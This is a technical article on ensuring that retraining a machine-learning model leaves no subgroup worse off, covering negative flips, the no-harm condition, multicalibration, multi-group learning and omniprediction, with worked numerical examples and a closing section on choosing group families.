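# Guaranteeing that no subgroup gets worse when a model is retrained

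## How a better average can hide a worse group

Organisations periodically retrain their machine-learning models on newer data or with a better method, and they usually judge the result by its average performance. The average can rise even as the model gets worse for some users. Suppose that 95% of users belong to one group and 5% to another, and that the model is right 90% of the time for both. After retraining, it is right 91.5% of the time for the large group and 81.5% for the small one. The average rises to 0.95 × 91.5 + 0.05 × 81.5 = 91.0%, although the small group's error rate has nearly doubled, from 10% to 18.5%. With the same gain in the large group, the small group's accuracy would have to fall by 28.5 points before the average stopped rising.

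In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced an extreme case with a model that reads single letters and digits. They trained the old version on 4,960 clean images and the new version on 24,800 images with 25% label noise between look-alikes (the digit 0 and the letter o, the letters i and l), which hurried human labellers also confuse. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, even though they had added no noise to its labels. A fraud filter that searches receipts for "G00gle" would work poorly after such an update. Because the noise was artificial, the experiment is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does.

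### The no-harm condition

A precise guarantee against this requires a few definitions. The old model is the one now in use, and the new model is its proposed retrained replacement. A loss measures how badly a model does on one case, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. A group is any set of people or inputs that a yes/no rule g(x) picks out, where x is whatever is on record about a case. In an audit, x may include the true answer, which allows groups such as "images that really show a 0". Groups may overlap, so a 70-year-old woman can belong to the women, the over-65s and the women over 65. The mass of a group, μ(g), is the share of all cases that fall in it, and its group loss, L_g, is the average loss inside it. When groups divide up the whole population without overlap, the overall loss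 is the sum of μ(g) × L_g, so a change in the loss of a group with mass 0.05 changes the overall loss by a twentieth as much.

The no-harm condition is then

L_g(new) ≤ L_g(old) + margin, for every g in G.

G is the group family, the set of groups the guarantee covers. The margin, fixed before testing, is the largest allowed increase in a group's loss. With a margin of one point, the update in the opening example fails because the small group's loss rose from 10% to 18.5%, above the limit of 11%. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) uses the same inequality with a margin of zero, but its baseline is an ordinarily trained model rather than the deployed model being replaced.

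The condition is relative to the old model, so if that model was bad for some group, a new model that is just as bad for them passes. Repairing an old injustice requires a further condition.

### Why retraining moves errors around

Retraining a model can change which cases it gets wrong, even when the data and method stay the same. Training a neural network starts from random weights, and many different final weights give about the same average error. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers of identical design, trained on the same data from different starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If gains and losses split evenly, replacing one model with the other adds errors on 5.2% of the images and corrects as many. This also happens with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.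 Srivastava and colleagues retrained one on the same credit-risk data with a new random seed. Accuracy averaged 70.5% over 25 trials. On average, the second model misclassified 5.5% of the cases that the first had got right, and about 22% of its mistakes were new.

*Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of a yes/no classifier to explain why errors change between training runs. A run gives case x the score m(x) + ε(x), where m(x) is the average score over all possible runs and ε(x) is that run's random deviation from the average. The classifier answers yes when the score passes a threshold. If m(x) is far from the threshold, nearly every run gives the same answer. If it is close, ε(x) decides the answer. The errors that change between runs should therefore be mostly on borderline cases. In the credit-risk experiment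 they mostly were, although one of the two models had been confident in some of those cases.

Such accidents don't always cancel out inside a large group. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports on many models, each trained on a small subset of a dataset and scored on the whole population. On many of the datasets, accuracy hardly varied from model to model, but the difference between groups' selection rates varied a good deal more. Small training sets probably exaggerate the effect, and the paper warns against treating its results as typical of industry.

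Other causes affect groups in a more predictable direction. If the new data contains a different mix of groups, the model fits those that now supply more of the examples (or, as with the digit 0, fits their bad labels). The training objective may also change. For example, teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions can make it decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) tries to limit this loss.

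A model's average performance can improve while one group does worse if the model gets a new input that only some people have. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rank emergency patients three hours after arrival, so that staff can look first at the 20% most likely to need admission. It compared an update that added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then, with an ordinary retrain on the old inputs. The model with laboratory results placed 38.4% of all the patients who were later admitted in the top 20%, against 35.9% for the ordinary retrain. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, it placed 4.2% in the top 20%, against 18.8% for the ordinary retrain. At a second hospital, the figures for untested patients were 4.9% and 22.6%.

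The update also gave these same patients better probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives a probability v, the outcome occurs with frequency v. Of the visits without laboratory results, 22.7% ended in admission. The ordinary retrain had predicted 33.9% on average, and the update predicted 26.7%. But the list has a limited number of places, which go to the patients ranked highest. The overestimate had raised untested patients in the ranking, and when the update corrected much of it, they dropped below patients with test results. The update reduced the group's calibration error but missed far more of its admissions. A no-harm promise therefore depends on the loss used to define it, and a developer who picks a convenient loss can keep the promise while still harming the group.

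### Negative flips

Concern about updates entered machine learning through research on people who work with a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update should be compatible with what users have learned about the old model. A doctor who knows when to trust a system can be misled by a more accurate one that makes errors where the old one did not. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training did not produce compatible updates, and they proposed a training objective that penalises new errors. Srivastava and colleagues extended the concern to software that relies on a model's output, under the name "backward compatibility". Yan and colleagues supplied the now usual term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, the reverse being a "positive flip".

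For a loss that counts errors, flips and group loss are tied together exactly. Within any group,

L_g(new) − L_g(old) = (share of negative flips) − (share of positive flips).

Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, so an update can have many negative flips and still lower the loss. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips between successive versions of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Going from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Of the 1,245 questions that the older model had answered correctly, the newer one missed 365, or 29.3%. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, which would give 12.2%, so comparing published flip rates requires knowing which definition each uses. Some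 of the flips were presumably lucky guesses that the newer model didn't repeat, since a model that gets 1,245 of 3,000 questions right is guessing on many of them, and the flips were concentrated where the older model had been unsure. On school mathematics problems, the newer model missed only 31 of the 1,196 that the older one had answered correctly.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the flip rate, though none of the methods described here eliminates negative flips. They usually rely on distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues weighted the imitation towards cases that the old model had right, and cut negative flips between two runs of the same network from 6.44% to 2.35% of test images, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the approach to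 language tasks. They posed the update as a constrained problem in which the flip rate had to be kept low, then relaxed it into a form that could be trained. For generative language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reports 40% fewer negative flips in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but only 1–5% fewer where the new model was far better than the old. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with classifiers that acquire new categories, and notes that protecting the old categories can leave the new ones poorly learned. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea from accuracy to robustness by counting cases where the old model withstood an attack and the new one does not.

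An update can improve the average and still make things worse for some users. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, give the example of someone whose photo searches stop working after an update. Better results for other people don't make up for that person's loss, and a new mistake may reduce trust more than a new success increases it. Srivastava and colleagues concede, however, that giving up some compatibility for accuracy can be the right choice when the stakes are low or the broken test cases rarely come up in use. The no-harm condition takes a middle position, letting gains offset losses within a group but not across groups.

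### Three demands that are easily confused with it

Much of the literature on fairness asks for equal performance between groups. This is a different thing from no harm, and can conflict with it. Take two groups, A and B, for which the old model is right 90% and 80% of the time, and three possible updates:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Lowest accuracy | No-harm condition, margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
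| Old model | 90% | 80% | 10 | 80% | |
| Update 1 | 82% | 78% | 4 | 78% | fails for A and B |
| Update 2 | 84% | 83% | 1 | 83% | fails for A |
| Update 3 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 80% | holds |

Update 1 more than halves the gap but makes both groups worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods that enforce parity often cause it without anyone having justified it. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that score an updated model and its frozen predecessor on the same labelled cases. That is the right comparison for a no-harm test, but these audits estimate the change in the gaps between groups, so they would record Update 1 as progress and Update 3 as a setback.

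Another requirement is that the worst-off group should do as well as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, prefer this to equal error rates because minimising the largest group error leaves no group with a higher error than it would have under equality. Where a group's error is strictly lower than that, equality can be reached only by deliberately making that group worse. By the minimax standard, Update 2 is the best of the three because it raises the lowest accuracy from 80% to 83%, even though Group A loses six points. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add that the chosen model should do "no unnecessary harm", meaning that no other available model would help one group without hurting another. This doesn't protect what a group already had, because moving from one such model to another generally makes some group worse off.

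Requiring no negative flips is stricter than the no-harm condition. If no case goes from right to wrong, no group's error rate can rise, but a group's error rate can also fall when some cases do flip. An update that breaks 30 cases in a group of 1,000 and repairs 50 lowers the group's error rate by two percentage points, with a negative flip rate of 3%. Copying the old model achieves zero flips, as Yan and colleagues point out, but improves nothing. To achieve zero flips with a retrained model, a developer would have to preserve every correct answer, and changing only the starting weights already changes the answer in about one case in twenty.

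### Why the promise cannot cover every group

A promise that no group at all gets worse is a promise about every single case, because any yes/no rule defines a group. One such rule picks out all the cases on which the new model does worse than the old one by more than the margin. If there are any such cases, they form a group on which the new model breaks the condition. For a loss that counts errors, the promise therefore rules out every negative flip. In the experiment with the two identical image classifiers, the flipped images form a group with a mass of about 5.2%, slightly larger than the small group in the opening example, and accuracy on it falls from 100% to 0%.

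This rule uses the true answers, which nobody has when the model is running, but restricting rules to what can be known in advance helps less than one would hope. Let d(x) be the expected extra loss from the new model on cases whose record is x. The cases where d(x) exceeds the margin form a group defined by x alone, and if that group has any mass, the condition fails on it. A developer would therefore have to show that the new model is good enough at every x. When x is a photograph or a full medical record, the same x rarely occurs twice, so d(x) can rarely be estimated by averaging over cases that share it.

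Somebody has to choose a family G of groups, and that choice determines which groups the guarantee covers. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which a reasonable-looking choice fails. They trained a model to tell positive from negative film reviews, then added new data in which some labels on reviews containing the word "comedy" were reversed. Over a range of noise levels, accuracy improved on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies, so a family made up of the two classes would have missed the loss. (The test set held only 400 reviews, so the size of the fall is uncertain.) They conclude that nobody can know beforehand which groups will suffer, and recommend counting flips over all cases and inspecting them. This is a sound way to find problems, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, because a flip count above zero is normal and the count alone cannot distinguish scattered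 errors from a loss that falls on one kind of person. Theories that do offer guarantees, such as multicalibration, which requires calibration inside every group of a family at once, start from a G that has already been specified.

### Why some margin always remains

Developers cannot observe L_g directly, so they estimate it by scoring both models on an audit set of labelled cases kept out of training. Even if the two models are equally good for a group, chance will make the new one look slightly worse about half the time, and no finite number of cases can distinguish a harm of exactly zero from a harm of a thousandth of a point. Sampling therefore cannot prove that a model meets a margin of zero unless the new model is better for the group by more than the estimate's error.

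How much harm an audit can miss in a group depends on how many of the group's cases it includes. If b is the share of negative flips in the group, c the share of positive flips, and n the number of the group's cases in the audit set, the estimated harm b − c has a standard error of about √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n). With b = c = 5.2%, as with the two image classifiers, and an audit set of 10,000 cases, the 95% upper limit on the harm is about 0.5 points above the estimate for a group with 95% of the cases, 2.4 points above for a group with 5%, and about 7.5 points above for a group with 0.5%, or 50 cases. The last figure is rough because it rests on about five flips. The small group's loss of 8.5 points in the opening example would be clear with 500 cases but barely distinguishable from noise with 50.

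Intervals widen for small groups in real audits too. Siddappa and colleagues break down the loss of alerts among untested patients by race. The 95% interval is 1.6 points wide for White patients, who have 373 such admissions per test set, and 10.8 points wide for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, who have 15. These intervals come from re-splitting one hospital's records, so they leave out uncertainty about patients elsewhere. An interval's stated confidence can also be wrong. In one simulated setting with 1,250 observations per reporting period, Ceross and Zhu found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.2% of the time when built by one standard method and 84.6% when built by another.

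The width shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Matching the majority's half-point precision for the 0.5% group would take 9,500 of its members, or 1.9 million cases if the developer samples at random. The developer could instead seek out that group's cases or accept a looser margin for it, but a looser margin gives the weakest guarantee to the people the average was already most likely to miss.

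## What multicalibration does and does not promise about an update

Multicalibration is the best-known guarantee that covers many overlapping groups at once. A perfectly multicalibrated new model can still do worse than the old one in a group, because the definition compares a model's predictions only with outcomes, without reference to the old model. Developers can prevent such a decline by also checking the new model's errors against the old model's predictions.

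### Definitions

Consider a model that predicts the probability p(x) of a yes/no outcome y, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The mildest demand is that its predictions be right on average in every group. This is multiaccuracy:

E[g(x) · (p(x) − y)] ≈ 0, for every g in G,

where E is the average over all cases, and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, the paper that introduced multicalibration, give an example of how little this asks. Suppose everyone in a group has a risk of 50%. A model that predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half is right on average, although it treats identical people in opposite ways.

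Calibration excludes such a model because it checks each predicted value separately, and only half of the people given a 1 experience the outcome. But calibration over the whole population is still a weak requirement. As Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, point out, a calibrated model can underestimate the outcome throughout one group if it overestimates it elsewhere. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration inside every group:

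E[y | p(x) = v, g(x) = 1] = v, for every g in G and every predicted value v.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow an error α. In each group, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the members, the average true risk of those given the value v must lie within α of v. Their motivating example is a lender whose model is fitted mainly to customers outside a disadvantaged community and gives everyone inside it the same low probability of repaying. If that probability is the community's average, the model is calibrated there, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. Multicalibration rules this out if some rule in the family picks out the qualified members. The family can be very large, for example every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

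But the rule must work before anyone knows the outcome. An audit can compare two models on "images that really show a 0", but no model can be calibrated on a group defined by its outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are calibrated in both. They are badly wrong on the first city's two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

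### Measuring the error

Real models are never exactly multicalibrated, and there are several ways to express the shortfall as one number. A common choice, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) calls canonical, adds up the bias over all predicted values within a group and then takes the worst group:

error = max over g of Σ_v Pr[p(x) = v] · |E[g(x) · (y − v) | p(x) = v]|.

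This measure weights each group's error by the group's mass, μ(g), so a small value can hide a large bias in a small group. If the predictions for a group with 0.5% of the cases are all 20 points too low, the group's error is 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. A group with half the cases has the same error when its predictions are all only 0.2 points too low. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports a version that divides each group's error by its mass before taking the largest. The argument for weighting is that an unweighted measure could be dominated by a group so rare that no realistic sample would contain it. A developer can use either version, but with the weighted one still has to divide by μ(g) to see how far off the predictions are for the people in a group.

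Whether the measure adds the biases or reports only the largest also matters. Suppose a model uses 100 predicted values and each contributes a bias of 0.001 in some group. The largest contribution is 0.001, but the sum is 0.1. According to *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023), the summed error converts into bounds on a model's losses. Earlier algorithms for data arriving one case at a time controlled the largest contribution, which gave weaker bounds.

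Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, start from a different question: how far would a model's predictions have to move before it was perfectly multicalibrated? They want a measure that reflects this distance and that an auditor can estimate from a finite sample. The two obvious candidates each fail one of these requirements:

- The distance from calibration in the worst group, weighted by mass, can be tiny for a model that needs large changes before that figure halves. Each group may need only a small correction, but overlapping groups can need different ones.
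- The distance to the nearest model that is calibrated in all groups at once can jump from 0 to 0.3 when the true risk at a single x changes by an arbitrarily small amount. No finite sample can detect such a change, so nobody can audit this distance.

They propose two equivalent measures that meet both requirements. One smooths out the jumps, and the other is the distance to a model that is also calibrated on the intersections of groups. These are better measures of how multicalibrated a model is, but a group may have been better off before an update even if the updated model's distance is zero.

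### How a multicalibrated model can do harm

Suppose half the people in a group have a true risk of 0.9 and half have a true risk of 0.1. The old model predicts these risks correctly. Its average squared error is 0.09, all of it due to chance, because outcomes vary even when the predicted risks are correct. The new model predicts 0.5 for everyone. Half the group experiences the outcome, so the new model is perfectly calibrated on the group, but its squared error is 0.25, nearly triple the old model's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar group, with risks of 1 and 0, to show why calibration on a large group is too weak.

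If a model is calibrated within a group, its squared error there is no higher than if it had assigned every member the group's average risk. In the example, the new model only just meets this standard. If the old model was no better than the group average, multicalibration is enough to prevent harm. If the old model did better by distinguishing among the group's members, multicalibration over G doesn't guarantee that the new model will do as well, unless G also contains groups that make the same distinctions. Adding the two halves to G would rule out the new model in the example, but the developer would have to know about them first.

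Multiaccuracy guarantees even less than multicalibration. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two yes/no features. The first splits the cases into a majority of two thirds and a minority of one third. In the majority, the outcome occurs exactly when the second feature is present, and in the minority exactly when it is absent. Linear or logistic regression on the two features, without an interaction term, predicts 2/3 when the second feature is present and 1/3 when it is absent. These predictions are right on average in the majority, in the minority, among cases with the second feature and among cases without it. Yet within the minority they rank cases backwards, and their squared error is 0.44, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 for every case.

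Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that one can make any model multicalibrated while adding less than 6α to its squared error, and that the error falls if this changes the predictions a lot. But this error is an average over the whole population, so some groups can still get worse if gains in others offset their losses.

Enlarging the family of groups can also make overall error worse. In a constructed example, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adds the group of all cases to a family with one other group. The algorithm, which always makes the largest available correction first, then makes a different series of corrections and ends with a higher overall squared error than with the smaller family. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives possible harm to other performance measures as one reason industry has made little use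 of multicalibration.

### Checking the new model against the old one's predictions

The extra condition that prevents harm follows from a short calculation. What follows is a worked derivation, with published precedents for its main step. Write p for the new model's prediction, q for the old model's and y for the outcome. Then, in every single case,

(q − y)² − (p − y)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − y).

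The left side is the old model's squared error minus the new model's, so a positive value means that the update helped. Multiply both sides by g(x), which is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and average over all cases. The left side becomes μ(g) × (L_g(q) − L_g(p)). On the right, the first term cannot be negative. The second splits into 2E[g·q·(p − y)] − 2E[g·p·(p − y)]. Now suppose that both of these averages are small:

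|E[g·p·(p − y)]| ≤ α and |E[g·q·(p − y)]| ≤ α.

Then the second term cannot fall below −4α, and dividing by μ(g) gives

L_g(p) ≤ L_g(q) + 4α/μ(g).

This is the no-harm condition for squared error with a margin of 4α/μ(g). Keeping the first term lowers the bound by the average squared change in the group's predictions. An update that satisfies both conditions can therefore harm a group only if that average is less than 4α/μ(g).

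The two conditions prevent different kinds of harm. The first, with p as the test function, limits overconfidence. Multicalibration over G implies it if the summed error described above is at most α. The backwards regression fails this condition because the average of p·(p − y) within the minority is 0.11. The second condition uses the old model, q, as the test function, and multicalibration over G does not imply it. In the group with risks of 0.9 and 0.1, the new model's prediction of 0.5 is too low by 0.4 where q is 0.9 and too high by 0.4 where q is 0.1. The average of q·(p − y) is (0.9 × −0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4)/2 = −0.16, so the new model fails the second condition. In general, this condition fails when the old model's predictions still contain information about the new model's errors.

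The tolerance α has to be very small. For a group with 5% of the cases and a margin of 0.01 in squared error, α can be at most 0.01 × 0.05/4 = 0.000125, and for a group with 0.5% of the cases, the limit is a tenth of that. An α of 0.001, though small for the population as a whole, would allow the 5% group's squared error to rise by 0.08.

Roth proves a closely related lemma in chapter 6 of the draft textbook *Uncertain*. It compares a calibrated model f with another model h on the cases where f predicts a particular value v. If h's squared error on those cases is lower than f's by at least α, then h(x)·(y − v) averages at least α/2 over them. So if h is uncorrelated with f's errors at each predicted value, h cannot have lower squared error than f. The proof uses the same algebra as the derivation above, but drops the squared term. Roth's lemma requires f to be calibrated and treats each predicted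 value separately, whereas that derivation needs only two averages per group and shows how the guarantee weakens as the group gets smaller. Setting h equal to the old model inside the group and the new model outside it gives a group version of Roth's lemma.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that if f satisfies both conditions exactly over the whole population for a comparison function c, then c's squared distance from the true risks equals f's squared distance from them plus the squared distance between c and f. They also show that full multicalibration is stronger than this result requires. Their hierarchy orders the notions by how each weights the errors. Multiaccuracy weights every case equally, the next level ("degree-2 multicalibration") weights each case by its prediction, and full multicalibration checks every narrow band of predictions separately. The first condition above belongs to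 the second level, and the condition on q is multiaccuracy with an unusual test function, so neither requires sorting predictions into bands.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some good updates fail them. Suppose that, in the same group, the old model had predicted 0.6 and 0.4 and the new one predicts 0.8 and 0.2. The squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Yet the averages of p·(p − y) and q·(p − y) are −0.03 and −0.01, so the bound guarantees only that the loss rises by no more than 0.12. A developer with enough labelled cases can instead compare the two models' losses in each group directly. The conditions are more useful during training, because a failed check can also be used to correct the model. Roth shows that if a test function is correlated with a model's errors, adding a suitable multiple of it to the predictions lowers the squared error.

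If the old model used an input that the new one no longer receives, q contains information that the new model may be unable to recover. The second check then fails for the groups in which that input mattered, however long the developer trains. The developer can fix this by restoring the input or by giving the new model the old model's prediction as an input.

### Competing with the old model in every group

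Multi-group learning makes the comparison between models part of the goal. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start from a family of groups G and a comparison class H of models. They ask for one model h such that

L_g(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of L_g(h′) + ε, for every g in G with at least a stated minimum mass.

The best h′ may differ from group to group, but the new model h must have a loss close to that of the best h′ in every group. To get a no-harm guarantee, a developer includes the old model in H. The new model's loss then exceeds the old one's by at most ε in every large enough group, so ε serves as the margin. If H also contains a freshly trained candidate, the new model performs nearly as well in each of these groups as the old model or the candidate, whichever is better there.

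When groups don't overlap, one can match the best model for each group by using that model on the group's members. When groups overlap, the same person may belong to groups with different best models, and whether a single model can match the best one for every group depends on the loss. It can if the loss is an average over cases, such as the error rate or squared error. Earlier work by Blum and Lykouris showed that this may be impossible if the loss is the mean of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

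This is because, within a group, this mean is lowest when the classifier says yes to exactly those members whose risk is above the group's average. Someone with a risk of 30% might belong to one group with an average of 20% and another with an average of 50%. The classifier would then have to say yes to this person to minimize the first group's loss, but no to minimize the second's. More generally, Rothblum and Yona show that the goal is always achievable for losses where the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and risk. Under a mild assumption, these are the only losses for which it is.

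This obstacle matters less for a no-harm promise than for multi-group learning in general. If H contains only the old model, keeping that model is a solution for any loss. The conflict arises when the developer also wants every group to share in the candidate's gains. With a loss such as the mean of the two error rates, some groups may then have to miss part of the gain, although none has to do worse than under the old model.

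Rothblum and Yona's method also makes it clear why checks on prediction errors can control losses. If outcomes occurred with the probabilities that a model p assigns, the best prediction for each person would follow from p, and no model in H could beat these predictions in any group. For each pair of a group and a comparison model, Rothblum and Yona construct a test that takes a sample of cases and checks whether the predictions based on p do about as well in that group as the comparison model. They then train p until none of these tests can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with p's probabilities. Since the tests pass on the simulated outcomes, they must nearly always pass on the real ones too.

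The guarantee depends on the choice of groups G and models H. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that define a group, or fill H with models that serve it badly. The second is harder in an update, because the old model is already in use and an auditor can insist that H include it, but the choice of groups can still be manipulated.

### Lower squared error, worse decisions

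The guarantees so far mostly concern squared error, but a model usually affects people through the decisions based on it. Suppose everyone in a group has a true risk of 0.6, and a clinic treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5. The old model predicts 0.9 for the group and the new one predicts 0.49. The new prediction is much closer to the truth, and the average squared error falls from 0.33 to 0.25. But the clinic, which used to treat everyone in the group, now treats nobody, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 40% to 60%.

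The no-harm condition therefore holds for squared error but fails badly for the error rate. The new model's bias of 11 points puts its prediction on the wrong side of the threshold, while the old model's larger bias of 30 points left its prediction on the correct side. Exact calibration would have prevented this, because the new model would have had to predict 0.6. Roth shows that if a model's summed calibration error is at most α, thresholding its predictions at 0.5 gives an error rate within 2α of the best achievable by any rule based on those predictions alone. That result only compares decision rules that use the same model, so it doesn't cover an old model that could distinguish between people to whom the new one gives the same prediction.

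To protect decisions against the old model as well, one can repeat the worked derivation with decisions in place of predictions. Let a be the new decision (1 if p ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise) and c the old one. In every case, the new model's error minus the old model's, each counted as 0 or 1, equals

(a − c)(1 − 2p) + 2(a − c)(p − y).

The first term is never positive, because a would be the better decision if p were the true risk. If E[g·a·(p − y)] and E[g·c·(p − y)] are both at most α in absolute value, the group's error rate can rise by at most 4α/μ(g). The test functions are now the two models' decisions. In the clinic example, the new model fails the check on c because its predictions are 11 points too low on average among the people the old model would have treated.

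### One predictor for many losses

Users of the same prediction may have different thresholds and weigh errors differently, and a developer may not know all their preferences at the time of the update. *Omnipredictors* (2021) shows that one predictor can serve many of them if it is multicalibrated with respect to a class C of functions, which need not be yes/no rules. Each user chooses whatever would minimise their expected loss if the predicted probability were correct. For every loss that is convex and doesn't change too steeply (a "Lipschitz" loss), the result is nearly as good as any function in C, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for each new such loss.

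The proof has three steps. First, multicalibration implies that, among cases with the same prediction v, a competitor c from the class has almost the same average whether or not the outcome occurs, so c adds almost no usable information about the outcome. Second, because the loss is convex, replacing c's outputs with their average cannot increase the expected loss, and it turns c into a rule that depends only on v. Third, apart from calibration error, the user's rule is the best one that depends only on v, so it does at least about as well as c.

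In Roth's version, for losses between 0 and 1, the total slack is (4 + 4L)α, where L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the prediction. The summed error is at most α, both for plain calibration and when each competitor is used as a test function.

This theorem averages over the whole population, but it can also be applied within a single group. The new model must be calibrated within the group and pass the check with g·q as a test function at every predicted value. If both summed errors are at most α, the new model's loss on the group exceeds the old model's by at most (4 + 4L)α/μ(g), for all these losses at once. Squared error has L = 2, which gives 12α/μ(g). This is three times the slack of the direct derivation, because the bound also covers losses that the developer hasn't yet specified. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives another way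 to get group guarantees by allowing losses that depend on information about the individual, which can include group membership.

Convexity matters because multicalibration is not enough for every Lipschitz loss. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that calibration is enough for any bounded loss when combined with multiaccuracy against all bounded functions of each competitor's output. If a competitor only answers yes or no, this multiaccuracy condition adds little to the ordinary one. A developer who wants to protect the old model's decisions, rather than its probabilities, therefore has fairly simple checks to pass.

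*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends omniprediction to outcomes that are amounts, such as costs or waiting times, although the model then has to predict several statistics of the outcome. Noarov and Roth show that, under technical conditions, multicalibration is possible for exactly those statistics that can be learned by minimising some loss. These include means and quantiles. They don't include the variance on its own, but a model can be multicalibrated for the mean and the variance together. A hospital could thus ask for multicalibrated predictions of median waiting times, but a promise about their variance would have to cover the mean as well.

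All these losses score one case at a time, but some real decisions depend on several cases at once. On a ranked list with limited places, like the one for emergency patients that Siddappa and colleagues studied, whether one patient gets a place depends on the predictions for the other patients, so no fixed threshold applies. Omniprediction doesn't cover such a list, so a developer has to measure the harm on the list itself.

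## Choosing groups that can be named and recognised

A no-harm promise covers only the groups in its family G, so a developer has to choose the family before testing an update. The simplest family contains groups defined by a single attribute, such as sex or age band. Richer families add groups defined by combinations of attributes, or every group that a simple enough rule can pick out. A developer can also run an algorithm that looks for groups where a model fails. Richer families protect more people but are harder to check, and none of them protects people whose records look the same as everyone else's.

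### Listed attributes and their intersections

A list is easy to check, because the developer only has to compare the old and new models' losses for each value of each attribute. It protects people from harm to a listed group, but not from harm to a combination of groups, such as older men. Suppose younger men, older men, younger women and older women each make up a quarter of users, and the old model is right 90% of the time for all of them. The new model is right 96% of the time for younger men and older women, and 86% of the time for older men and younger women. Accuracy rises to 91% for men, for women, for younger users and for older users, so the update passes on every listed group even though accuracy falls by four points for half the users.

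*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example, a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in four datasets of 396 to 2,053 cases. They trained models to have equal false-positive rates for each single attribute, then searched for groups that combined attributes and often found large differences between them. They measured these differences on the training data, so the results may not carry over to new cases.

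Adding intersections to the family solves this problem, but their number grows quickly. An attribute with k values gives k + 1 options, because a group can also be defined without it. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories, four regions and disability (yes or no) give 19 groups based on one attribute, but 3 × 6 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 1,890 when intersections and the group of everyone are included. One more yes/no attribute would triple that to 5,670.

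The 480 smallest groups each specify all five attributes. If the no-harm condition holds in each of them, it holds in all 1,890 groups, because every larger group's loss is a weighted average of the losses of the smallest groups within it. But an audit set of 10,000 cases would contain only about 21 cases per small group, so in practice the developer has to test the larger groups too.

### Rules of limited complexity

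A family can also contain every group that a certain kind of rule picks out, including groups nobody has thought of. The rules might be small decision trees, or linear threshold rules, which add up weighted inputs and include a person if the total passes a cut-off. There can be infinitely many rules, but their complexity must be limited, since unlimited rules could pick out exactly the cases that the new model gets wrong. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can split into included and excluded in every possible way. For linear threshold rules, it is one more than the number of inputs.

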